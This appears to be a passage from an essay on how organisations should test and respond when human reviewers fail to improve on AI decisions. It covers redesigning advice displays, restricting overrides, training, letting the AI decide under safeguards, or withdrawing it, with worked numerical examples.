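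They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. A search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions while its plan is still developing. They add that agents are changing faster than researchers can study how they affect users. That seems a good reason not to wait for adaptation, though it doesn't show that people won't adapt.

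### When the checks fail

An organisation should decide before launch which results would count as failure, because afterwards it will have money and reputation invested in the system. If the system does fail, the right response depends on why the reviewers aren't helping.

If reviewers who can't see the AI's answer catch errors that equally skilled reviewers miss when they can see it, people have the ability to catch those errors but the display is interfering. The natural choice is then to redesign the advice, for instance by showing evidence without a verdict, which costs less than hiring or retraining people. The organisation should repeat the planted-error test afterwards and also count harmful overrides, since the new display may only make people reject more of the AI's advice, whether it is right or wrong.

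Narrowing the person's role works better when their overrides help in some kinds of case and hurt in others. Suppose a doctor overrides an AI in 50 of 1,000 cases. In 30 of them, the doctor relies on the patient's history, which the AI hasn't seen. Of these overrides, 25 correct an error and 5 introduce one. In the other 20, the doctor disagrees about the image, and only 4 overrides correct an error while 16 introduce one. Altogether, the overrides add 0.8 percentage points to the AI's accuracy. If the doctor could override only because of the history, the overrides would add 2 points, and the doctor would save the time spent on images. With so few overrides, part of the pattern may be due to chance, so the hospital should confirm it on new cases before changing the rules.

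Training is worthwhile when reviewers miss errors that experts reliably catch, but it won't help if even the best experts can't spot them. It also leaves the organisation with people who can take over when the system fails or decide an appeal. But training is slow, and the organisation may have to repeat it whenever a new model makes different mistakes.

When nobody available improves on the AI, the organisation can openly let it decide. This avoids the problems of a nominal review, but other safeguards have to replace the reviewers. People should still answer a random sample of cases independently, anyone affected needs a real way to appeal, and somebody must have the power to stop the system. In the EU, a significant decision about a person would also have to meet one of the conditions in Article 22 of the GDPR. Once the AI Act's high-risk duties apply, its Article 14 will still require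 people who can oversee the system.

Withdrawing the system is right if the person and the AI together do worse than the person alone and the AI isn't good enough to decide by itself. It is also right if the AI's errors are too harmful to leave uncorrected and nobody can correct them, or if the organisation cannot find out how often the AI is wrong. But if the AI is right in 90% of cases and people alone in 70%, returning to people alone means 200 more errors in every 1,000 cases than the AI would make by itself. An organisation in that position could first try restricting the AI to decisions that are easy to reverse.
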